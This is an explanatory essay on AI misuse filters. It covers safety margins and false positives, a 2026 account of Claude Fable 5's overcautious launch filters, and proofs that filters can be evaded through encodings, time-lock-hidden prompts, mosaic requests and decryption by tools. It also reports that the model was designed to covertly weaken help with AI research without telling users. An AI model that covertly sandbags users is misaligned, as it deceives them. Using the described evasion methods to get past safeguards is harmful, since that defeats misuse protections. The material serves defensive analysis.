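A developer can deliberately set a filter to block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. The developer accepts more false positives to be more confident that the filter will catch harmful requests, including disguised ones.

Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 1 and a certain disguise lowers every score by 0.3. The numbers are invented:

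| Request | Score in plain words | Score in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a faulty login page | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Search a program for known security flaws | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Write software that breaks into a system | 0.95 | 0.65 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the filter blocks the harmful request in plain words but misses the disguised version. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks both, but it also blocks a plain request to search for known flaws, which a programmer might have good reason to make. A disguised request for that search still gets past the filter, but the attacker gains little from it.

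A wider margin helps only if the disguise lowers the filter's score by a limited amount. If the filter cannot read an encoding at all, the score may show no sign of harm, and no practical threshold will catch the prompt by its meaning. The developer would then need a decoder or a rule that blocks unreadable text, but such a rule also blocks some legitimate requests.

Where a legitimate request falls depends on the developer's policy as well as the filter's accuracy. In a post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic divides security work into four categories:

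| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Claude Fable 5's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing malware or ransomware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
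| Benign use | Debugging, taking malware apart to study it, analysing logs | Allow; any block is likely to be a false positive |

The filter intentionally blocks some legitimate requests, such as those from a professional hired by a bank to test its defences. The professional would consider these requests wrongly blocked, but Anthropic does not count them as false positives, because the company uses that term only for uses the classifier is not intended to block. The published false-positive rate can therefore be low even if the filter frustrates many professionals.

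### Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic tried an unusually wide safety margin for the misuse filters on Claude Fable 5. This case isn't specific to encoded requests, but an operator who wants to block suspicious encodings faces the same trade-off between caution and usability.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice.

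According to early data, this fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure cannot be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests that the cascade with a probe refused, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and the flags were spread at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, roughly five times the cascade's rate. Fable 5's filters also screened for much more than weapons.

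Anthropic set the wide margin partly because it was no longer sure that its earlier classifiers, which blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons, were enough against well-resourced attackers. Newer models could do more real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic also wanted to make the model available for other work as soon as possible, rather than wait for a more precise filter. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, described the approach to Axios as "deliberately more conservative" (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)).

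Users soon complained. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, objected that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain what a prion is without handing the question to a weaker model. Prions are misfolded proteins that cause brain diseases, and introductory biology courses cover them. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

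A hidden safeguard drew stronger criticism. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the 319-page system card disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately weaken its help with building advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic. At 10 million requests a day, that would be 3,000 weakened answers.

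Critics mainly objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or make clear that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging other people's, which would concentrate power. Anthropic defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. On 10 June it apologised and said that it would make the safeguard visible and that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

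Two days later, Anthropic withdrew both models for a different reason. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

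Anthropic judged the technique minor because, in its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. By this account, the technique had reached only into the safety margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it named the models it had compared, including two from OpenAI. The withdrawal also disrupted far more legitimate work than the filters' false alarms had, since it stopped all sessions for almost three weeks, while fallback had affected fewer than 5% of them.

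The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more. Since coding is one of the model's main uses, even a small increase in these false positives could affect many people.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a more precise biology filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Users could ask about laboratory results, symptoms and textbook biology with far fewer interruptions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, now to the newer Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

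The 85% reduction also suggests how imprecise the launch filter was. If the new filter still catches nearly all the requests Anthropic wants to block, about 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks were requests that the company had no lasting reason to divert. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research but gave no miss rate, so some of the reduction could have come from weaker protection.

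Anthropic had expected many of these false positives and preferred them to holding the model back for better safeguards, which it estimated would have delayed access by weeks or months. That trade-off suited programmers, whose work the biology filter rarely affects, but biologists got little of the benefit and most of the inconvenience.

### Fallback and notices

A false alarm does much less harm if a weaker model answers the request than if the system refuses it. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, measured the difference on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The newsletter The Batch reports in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions the filters flagged. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.6%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

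The 38-point gap comes from flagged questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the filters must have flagged at least 38% of the test. These are exam questions from a public collection, not attempts to build a weapon. The filters severely disrupted work in science but were almost unnoticeable in most work. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks only from 75.1% to 74.9%.

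Fallback works less well when a task needs the stronger model. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long autonomous tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without interruption. When safeguards rerouted some or all of the work to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The two groups contained different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

A fallback model also has to be safe enough to answer the attacks that the filter caught. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers reliably divert those tasks. An attacker who triggers the filter therefore gets no more help than Opus 4.8 already offered.

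The restaurant could send flagged messages to a second chatbot that knows the menu and the allergens but has never received the recipe. Using a weaker model would not protect the recipe if that model also had it in its instructions. A guest who pastes a garbled booking confirmation could still get a table from the second chatbot, which would have no recipe to reveal to an attacker who writes in Base64. The restaurant could therefore filter encoded text much more strictly, since a false alarm would barely affect the guest.

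With a notice, users know that the answer came from a different model and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Without one, a researcher might mistake a weakened answer for the best the model can do. The argument for secrecy is that attackers can also use the notice to learn which wording triggered the filter. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Fable 5's notice appeared in a separate log entry instead of the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Customers who connected to the model through their own software received a refusal unless they had enabled fallback to another model.

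An operator can limit what a notice reveals by saying only that a safeguard intervened, not which part of the message triggered it. But for a filter against encodings, a more specific notice may be better. "Please send this in plain text" is enough for a user with a harmless message to fix the problem, and an attacker who follows the advice must send the request in a form the filter can read.

### Appeals and vetted access

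Anthropic's post on its cybersecurity safeguards gives an e-mail address for feedback and mentions a reward programme for people who find jailbreaks, but it describes no procedure for appealing a wrongly blocked request.

Reviewing appeals can take little staff time if the refusal rate is low. At 5,000 refusals a day, if users appeal 2% of them and each appeal takes five minutes to review, the work would take a little over eight hours a day. At 100,000 refusals a day, it would take about 167 hours, or more than 20 full-time reviewers. A high false-positive rate therefore adds to the review work as well as blocking more legitimate requests.

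Appeals work particularly well for encoded text because a reviewer can decode a Base64 string, find a harmless settings file and allow it. With a virology question, the reviewer and the user may agree on what it says and disagree only about why the user wants to know. The post on biology safeguards gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Someone with worse intentions could describe the same work.

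Vetted access deals with that problem by checking the person instead of the request. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software, and planned a separate programme for a small number of life scientists. If attackers are rarer among verified researchers than in general traffic, a flag on a researcher's request is more likely to be a false alarm, so the operator can justify a more lenient threshold for researchers.

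Verification takes time, however, and favours people with an institution behind them. A student or an independent security researcher may have an equally legitimate purpose but less evidence for it. Accounts with fewer restrictions are also more attractive to thieves, so an operator still needs to monitor them. The restaurant could simply give its kitchen staff a separate login, so that it would not have to rely on a guest's claim to be the new cook.

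### Retraining on wrongly blocked requests

Appeals and user complaints can show a developer which requests the filter wrongly blocks. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses of biology in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier.

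Better training examples can reduce false positives without making the filter's threshold more lenient. Cunningham and colleagues suggest collecting data more typical of real traffic and generating artificial examples close to the intended boundary between allowed and blocked requests. For encoded text, the pairs of harmful and harmless Base64 prompts that make a fair test could also serve as training examples.

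An attacker could report a correctly blocked request as a mistake, so somebody has to check each complaint before using it to train the filter. The developer also has to repeat the robustness tests after training, because attackers could use the new exceptions to disguise harmful requests.

A developer can use wrongly blocked requests as evidence only if it keeps them for a while. Anthropic began requiring all traffic on its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, partly to identify false positives, and said it would not use the data to train new Claude models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because the policy would have required its secret questions to be stored.

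### The position in late 2026

In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that the model's cybersecurity safeguards wrongly flagged fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but still triggered more readily than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic chose this wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks. Improvements in a model's capability can therefore offset some of the reduction in false positives.

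Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, still warns that the safeguards send many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models. Most applications route flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, but customers who use their own software must set up this fallback themselves. Vetted access has grown into two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists, which Anthropic had recently expanded, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

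On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models until its safeguards against misuse improve. The pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which was not prompted by any specific incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

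In June, Anthropic released a model before its filters were precise, accepting that they would block some legitimate requests. Under the November policy, everyone waits for the next model, including programmers and writers whom the filters would hardly have affected. The length of the wait depends on how quickly Anthropic can improve its filters, and the company did not publish a false-positive rate it would consider acceptable.

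## What can filters not stop, however good they are?

Two groups of researchers have published proofs that certain kinds of filter must always miss something, however accurate developers make them. These proofs concern extreme cases, but filters also fail in more ordinary ways, such as when an attacker splits a task into harmless pieces or when some traffic never reaches the filter.

### A private code between user and model

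Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from the idea that encoding a forbidden text does not make it acceptable if the reader can decode it. A filter that judges answers by their meaning must therefore give the sauce recipe and an encoded copy of it the same verdict. From this they argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose the filter allows some answers and forbids others. It allows "We open at six" and forbids the recipe.
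2. A reversible code can pair any text with any other, so there is a code that turns the recipe into "We open at six".
3. The model can apply any code that a user describes, and the user may know how to reverse it.
4. "We open at six" could therefore be the recipe in disguise, and the filter has to forbid it.

The same argument works for every answer the filter allows, so a consistent filter has to forbid everything or allow everything.

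The second step is weaker in practice than it looks, because a guest whose codebook lists the recipe next to "We open at six" already has the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would usually need a code they can use without knowing the answer in advance, such as a cipher, and enciphered text often looks odd enough to flag.

They also describe a worst case that avoids this problem. Even if a chatbot could give only two answers, a user could have it convert a forbidden text into bits and reveal one bit per conversation. A 500-character recipe, at eight bits per character, would take 4,000 conversations. The method works only if the input filter lets the user explain it, and 4,000 strange requests would be easy to find in a log.

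Another argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A prompt can contain a program, such as one that decodes the rest of the prompt, so no filter can work out in every case what such a prompt will produce. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. The same limit applies to virus scanners, which are still useful.

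### A filter with less time than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a result about prompts that look completely ordinary. In plain words, their main theorem is:

*Take any program that writes varied, innocent prompts. If time-lock puzzles exist, there is a second program, about as fast, and a language model that produces harmful answers to the second program's prompts, while no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two programs' prompts apart.*

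A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can read after doing a fixed amount of computation, but not sooner. Making the puzzle takes very little time. The best-known version, which Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, uses repeated squaring:

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n, where n is the product of two prime numbers

If the primes are 5 and 11, n is 55. With r = 2 and t = 10, the solver starts from 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 55 each time. The results are 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16.

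Whoever made the puzzle knows the two primes and can take a shortcut. The exponent 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. Dividing 2²⁴ by 55 also leaves 16. With huge primes and a very large t, the shortcut saves nearly all the work. Cryptographers believe that a solver who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, however many processors are available.

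The proof combines the puzzle with the randomness of ordinary writing:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. To anyone without the solution, the result looks like random digits.
2. A program that writes varied prompts makes random choices between words. The attacker uses the encrypted digits to make those choices, so the prompt reads like any other question about opening hours.
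3. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request.
4. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the prompt gives nothing away.

The filter may learn from the model's behaviour beforehand, but it lacks full access to the model's internals while it screens prompts. Ball and colleagues prove related results for stronger filters under other conditions. In the table, a polynomial-time filter is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, which is the usual definition of "efficient". A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

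| What the filter screens | Filters covered | Cryptographic assumption | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those significantly faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles | A model that unpacks the hidden request |
| Prompts | All polynomial-time filters | One-way functions | The model and the attacker share a secret key |
| Prompts | All polynomial-time filters | Public-key encryption | The model has a public key and a matching secret one |
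| Prompts and answers together | All polynomial-time filters, even slower ones than the model | Time-lock puzzles | Harm that the filter cannot compute from the text |

Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, such as paraphrasers. If a watermark in the text can survive the filter's edits, a hidden request can too.

The proof in the last row of the table is less relevant to encoded jailbreaks than it seems. In it, an answer is harmful because of a hidden message that would take an enormous amount of computation to extract. This could describe a business plan whose consequences nobody can foresee. It fits a request for a recipe less well, because the attacker has to be able to read the answer.

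Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain using a flaw that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. But that flaw was in software people were already using, while the theorem only shows that a vulnerable model could exist. An operator has more reason to worry if the model comes from an untrusted source than if its supplier has no motive to build in a secret channel.

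### If the cryptographic assumptions fail

Time-lock puzzles, one-way functions and public-key encryption all rest on problems that nobody has proved to be hard, so a mathematical breakthrough could undermine the theorems, though not every breakthrough would.

A method that solves hard logic problems in less than exponential time does not by itself break these assumptions. They require problems that no polynomial-time program can solve, and a problem can be that hard without needing exponential time. For example, the squaring puzzle is secure only if factoring large numbers is hard, and mathematicians have long had factoring methods that are faster than exponential. A better method could still force some cryptographic systems to use longer keys. Faster methods for problems already solvable in polynomial time do not affect these assumptions.

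A practical proof that P equals NP would be much more serious, because computers could then quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, including all of these cryptographic problems. Nobody knows yet whether P equals NP. A large quantum computer could also break the squaring puzzle, though newer time-lock puzzles based on the Learning With Errors problem might survive.

Real filters would work little better even if the impossibility theorems didn't hold. Llama Guard, for example, misses most Base64 prompts, although decoding Base64 doesn't require breaking any encryption.

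### How much the theorems leave possible

Both proofs show that a bad case exists, but not how common it is. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated encoding in its logs of real attackers. *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, a commentary on those logs by the consultancy Convective, recommends checking a user's authorisation outside the model, a check that works however cleverly the user writes.

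An attacker also needs a model that can do the decoding. Complicated ciphers often make the answers worse, and Glukhov and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with their bit-by-bit scheme. But they expected tools to remove this difficulty, since a model that can run code can apply a cipher without mistakes.

A model usually learns a private code from the prompt, where a filter that sees the whole exchange can read it. If the model learned the code earlier, for instance through fine-tuning, the exchange would not contain the key. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their proof about private codes does not cover filters that see the whole exchange, although Rice's theorem and the problem of harm split into pieces still apply to them.

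Neither proof rules out a filter that reads the model's activations. In Ball and colleagues' main theorem, the model has to decrypt the harmful request before it can obey, and a linear probe may be able to detect this. Glukhov and colleagues warn that guarantees for such methods could be hard to establish.

The main theorem would also not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues object that an operator with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. Self-assessment, in which the protected model does the screening, weakens the first objection because it requires little extra computation, but it makes the second more pressing. A monitor that reviews stored conversations overnight can take as long over each one as the model did, so a time-lock puzzle no longer protects the attacker.

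An operator can prevent most of the damage without stopping every attack. Suppose an attacker needs ten forbidden answers and the filter misses 30% of attempts. If the operator suspends an account at the first flag and the misses are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers from one account is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. The real chance is higher, because the attacker can open new accounts or find a disguise that works every time. The operator would also need to review flags before suspending anyone, because some would be false alarms.

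Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the matter as a computer security problem, where engineers rarely expect a perfect barrier. They suggest access controls that keep untrusted text away from sensitive data and tools. The restaurant can apply this by leaving the recipe out of its chatbot's instructions.

### Screening again after each tool step

Many models can now run programs, open files and read web pages while they work. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers found instructions could escape checks on the original input if a model's tools decrypted them afterwards.

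A decoding layer in front of the model cannot solve this if the text needs a key or a program that becomes available only later. The operator has to screen the text again each time its form changes:

- the user's message, before the model reads it
- whatever a tool returns, before the model reads it
- any command or file the model sends to a tool, before the tool acts on it
- the final answer, before the user sees it

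If a restaurant guest attaches an encoded booking form, the chatbot may use a tool to decode it. The filter should judge the decoded form as if the guest had typed it into the chat. If the form contains another encoded passage and the chatbot decodes that too, the filter should check the new text. The check has to sit between the tool and the model, because screening only the conversation the user sees would miss text that passes between the two.

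The extra checks take time and produce more false alarms. At the 255 milliseconds that Ahmed and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 2, a task with 40 tool steps would need about ten seconds of checking if the filter screened only what the tools returned. If each check wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts and the errors were independent, about 4% of such tasks would get at least one false alarm. Stopping a long task for every alarm would be wasteful, so the operator could instead withhold the flagged text and let the model continue, or ask a person to review it.

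### Harm split across many requests

Glukhov and colleagues use "mosaic prompts" to mean requests that are harmless individually but harmful in combination. Their main example is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can have ordinary uses, so someone who knows how they fit together can ask for each one in a separate conversation. Glukhov and colleagues credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar idea, in which several robots each perform an innocent-looking action and together poison a person.

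The restaurant has a milder version of this problem. A guest may ask whether the house sauce contains celery, and the chatbot must answer truthfully because the guest may be allergic. The answers to sixty such questions reveal most of the ingredients. A filter that checks one question at a time should let each one through, and a perfect decoder would not help because nothing is encoded.

The attacker must still know what to ask and how to combine the answers. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user who asked for a text letter by letter would have to know the text already. The method therefore suits skilled attackers better than beginners. In its post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic similarly warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous biology tasks look like ordinary research.

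Offline monitoring addresses split requests by analysing stored conversations together. It can use evidence too weak to justify blocking any single request. Suppose a sensitive filter flags 1% of an ordinary customer's requests and 5% of an attacker's. A single flag is weak evidence of an attack, but over 200 requests each, the ordinary customer will collect two flags on average and the attacker ten. Only about one in 25,000 ordinary customers would reach ten flags, compared with more than half of attackers.

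This calculation assumes that the filter flags ordinary customers at random. But a chemist or a security researcher may trigger it every day, so a person still has to read the conversations before the operator closes an account.

Attackers can split a harmful task into pieces and send them from several accounts. An operator can look for accounts that share payment details or send nearly identical text, but legitimate users in the same office or university may look connected too. If the pieces go to different companies' models, no single company sees the whole task.

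Like self-assessment, offline monitoring comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can show developers what their filters missed. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 covers December 2025 through August 2026 and describes cases of misuse (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic assesses how much faster, more widely or more deeply each attacker could work with AI. It sees a bigger danger in the speed and reach that AI gives attackers across all stages of a cyberattack than in AI-written exploits alone.

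### Customers who allow no data retention

Offline monitoring needs stored conversations, but many companies do not want their AI supplier to keep any, such as banks and hospitals that may send confidential records to a model. Under zero data retention, the supplier analyses prompts and answers as they arrive and then discards them. An ordinary filter can still stop an encoded request, but nobody can later connect that request with others from the same customer.

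The 30-day storage rule Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 conflicted with this arrangement. According to Anthropic's help page, the rule affected only organisations with zero data retention, because the company already kept conversations from its consumer plans. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic justified the rule by citing attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks.

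After businesses objected, Anthropic announced a compromise together with Fable 5.1. Customers store the conversations in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems check them. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until its system was ready, and that the system entered public beta in November.

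The customer controls the encryption keys and decides who has access. When the monitor flags something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The customer therefore needs staff to handle the alerts.

This should work well against a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password, since the customer wants to catch both. It offers much less protection if the customer itself is the attacker, because the alert would go to the people responsible. Separate storage probably also makes it harder to connect requests spread over several customers. Checking customers before giving them access therefore matters more than it would if the supplier read the alerts.

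Storage periods also limit what a monitor can find. With 30 days of history, it would miss someone who sends one piece of a task every two months. An operator could delete the text and keep only the number of flags on each account. This would reveal less about customers, but a reviewer couldn't tell whether an old flag was a false alarm.

### Traffic that never reaches the filter

A filter that stops 99% of attacks but runs on only 90% of traffic stops about 89% of attacks, if the attacks are spread evenly across traffic. If attackers know which traffic is unfiltered, the filter may stop almost none.

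Anthropic disclosed a large gap of this kind in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, its bioweapon classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

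The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that one of those companies could probably have hired a malicious person, for instance as a red-teamer.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming exercises. So few flagged transcripts among 133 million exchanges suggest that few people, if any, used the gap to seek help with weapons. But the check covered what people wrote, not the models' answers, so it shares the weaknesses of an input filter. It could have missed an encoded request or a task split into harmless pieces.

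thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the disclosure, agrees with Anthropic that the main concern is the likelihood of similar mistakes that nobody has found yet. The commentary also mentions a smaller incident in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. In neither case did anyone need a jailbreak.

Operators can look for such gaps with a simple daily test. The restaurant could choose a harmless phrase that its filter should always block and send it through every route to the chatbot, including the website, the telephone app and the staff login. If the phrase gets through or is missing from the log, somebody needs to investigate. Separate controls for blocking and logging would also help, because a mistake with one setting would leave the other working.

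### Models that anyone can download

External filters protect a model only while the operator controls access to it. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without an input filter, an output filter or a probe, so they don't need to encode prompts to get past one. They can also keep their conversations private, so the developer can't monitor them.

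A user who has a model's weights still faces its safety training, but can weaken it by training the model further. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, creates a similar problem for models whose weights are secret. According to the commentary on the risk report, the new model may acquire the original's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards.

Filters cannot stop a person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it without them to get help with a weapon. For that kind of harm, a filter on a company's hosted model mainly withholds the help that model can give beyond what the best downloadable model already offers. A restaurant that runs an open-weight model on its own computer can still use filters to protect its recipe, because its guests can reach that copy only through the chat window.
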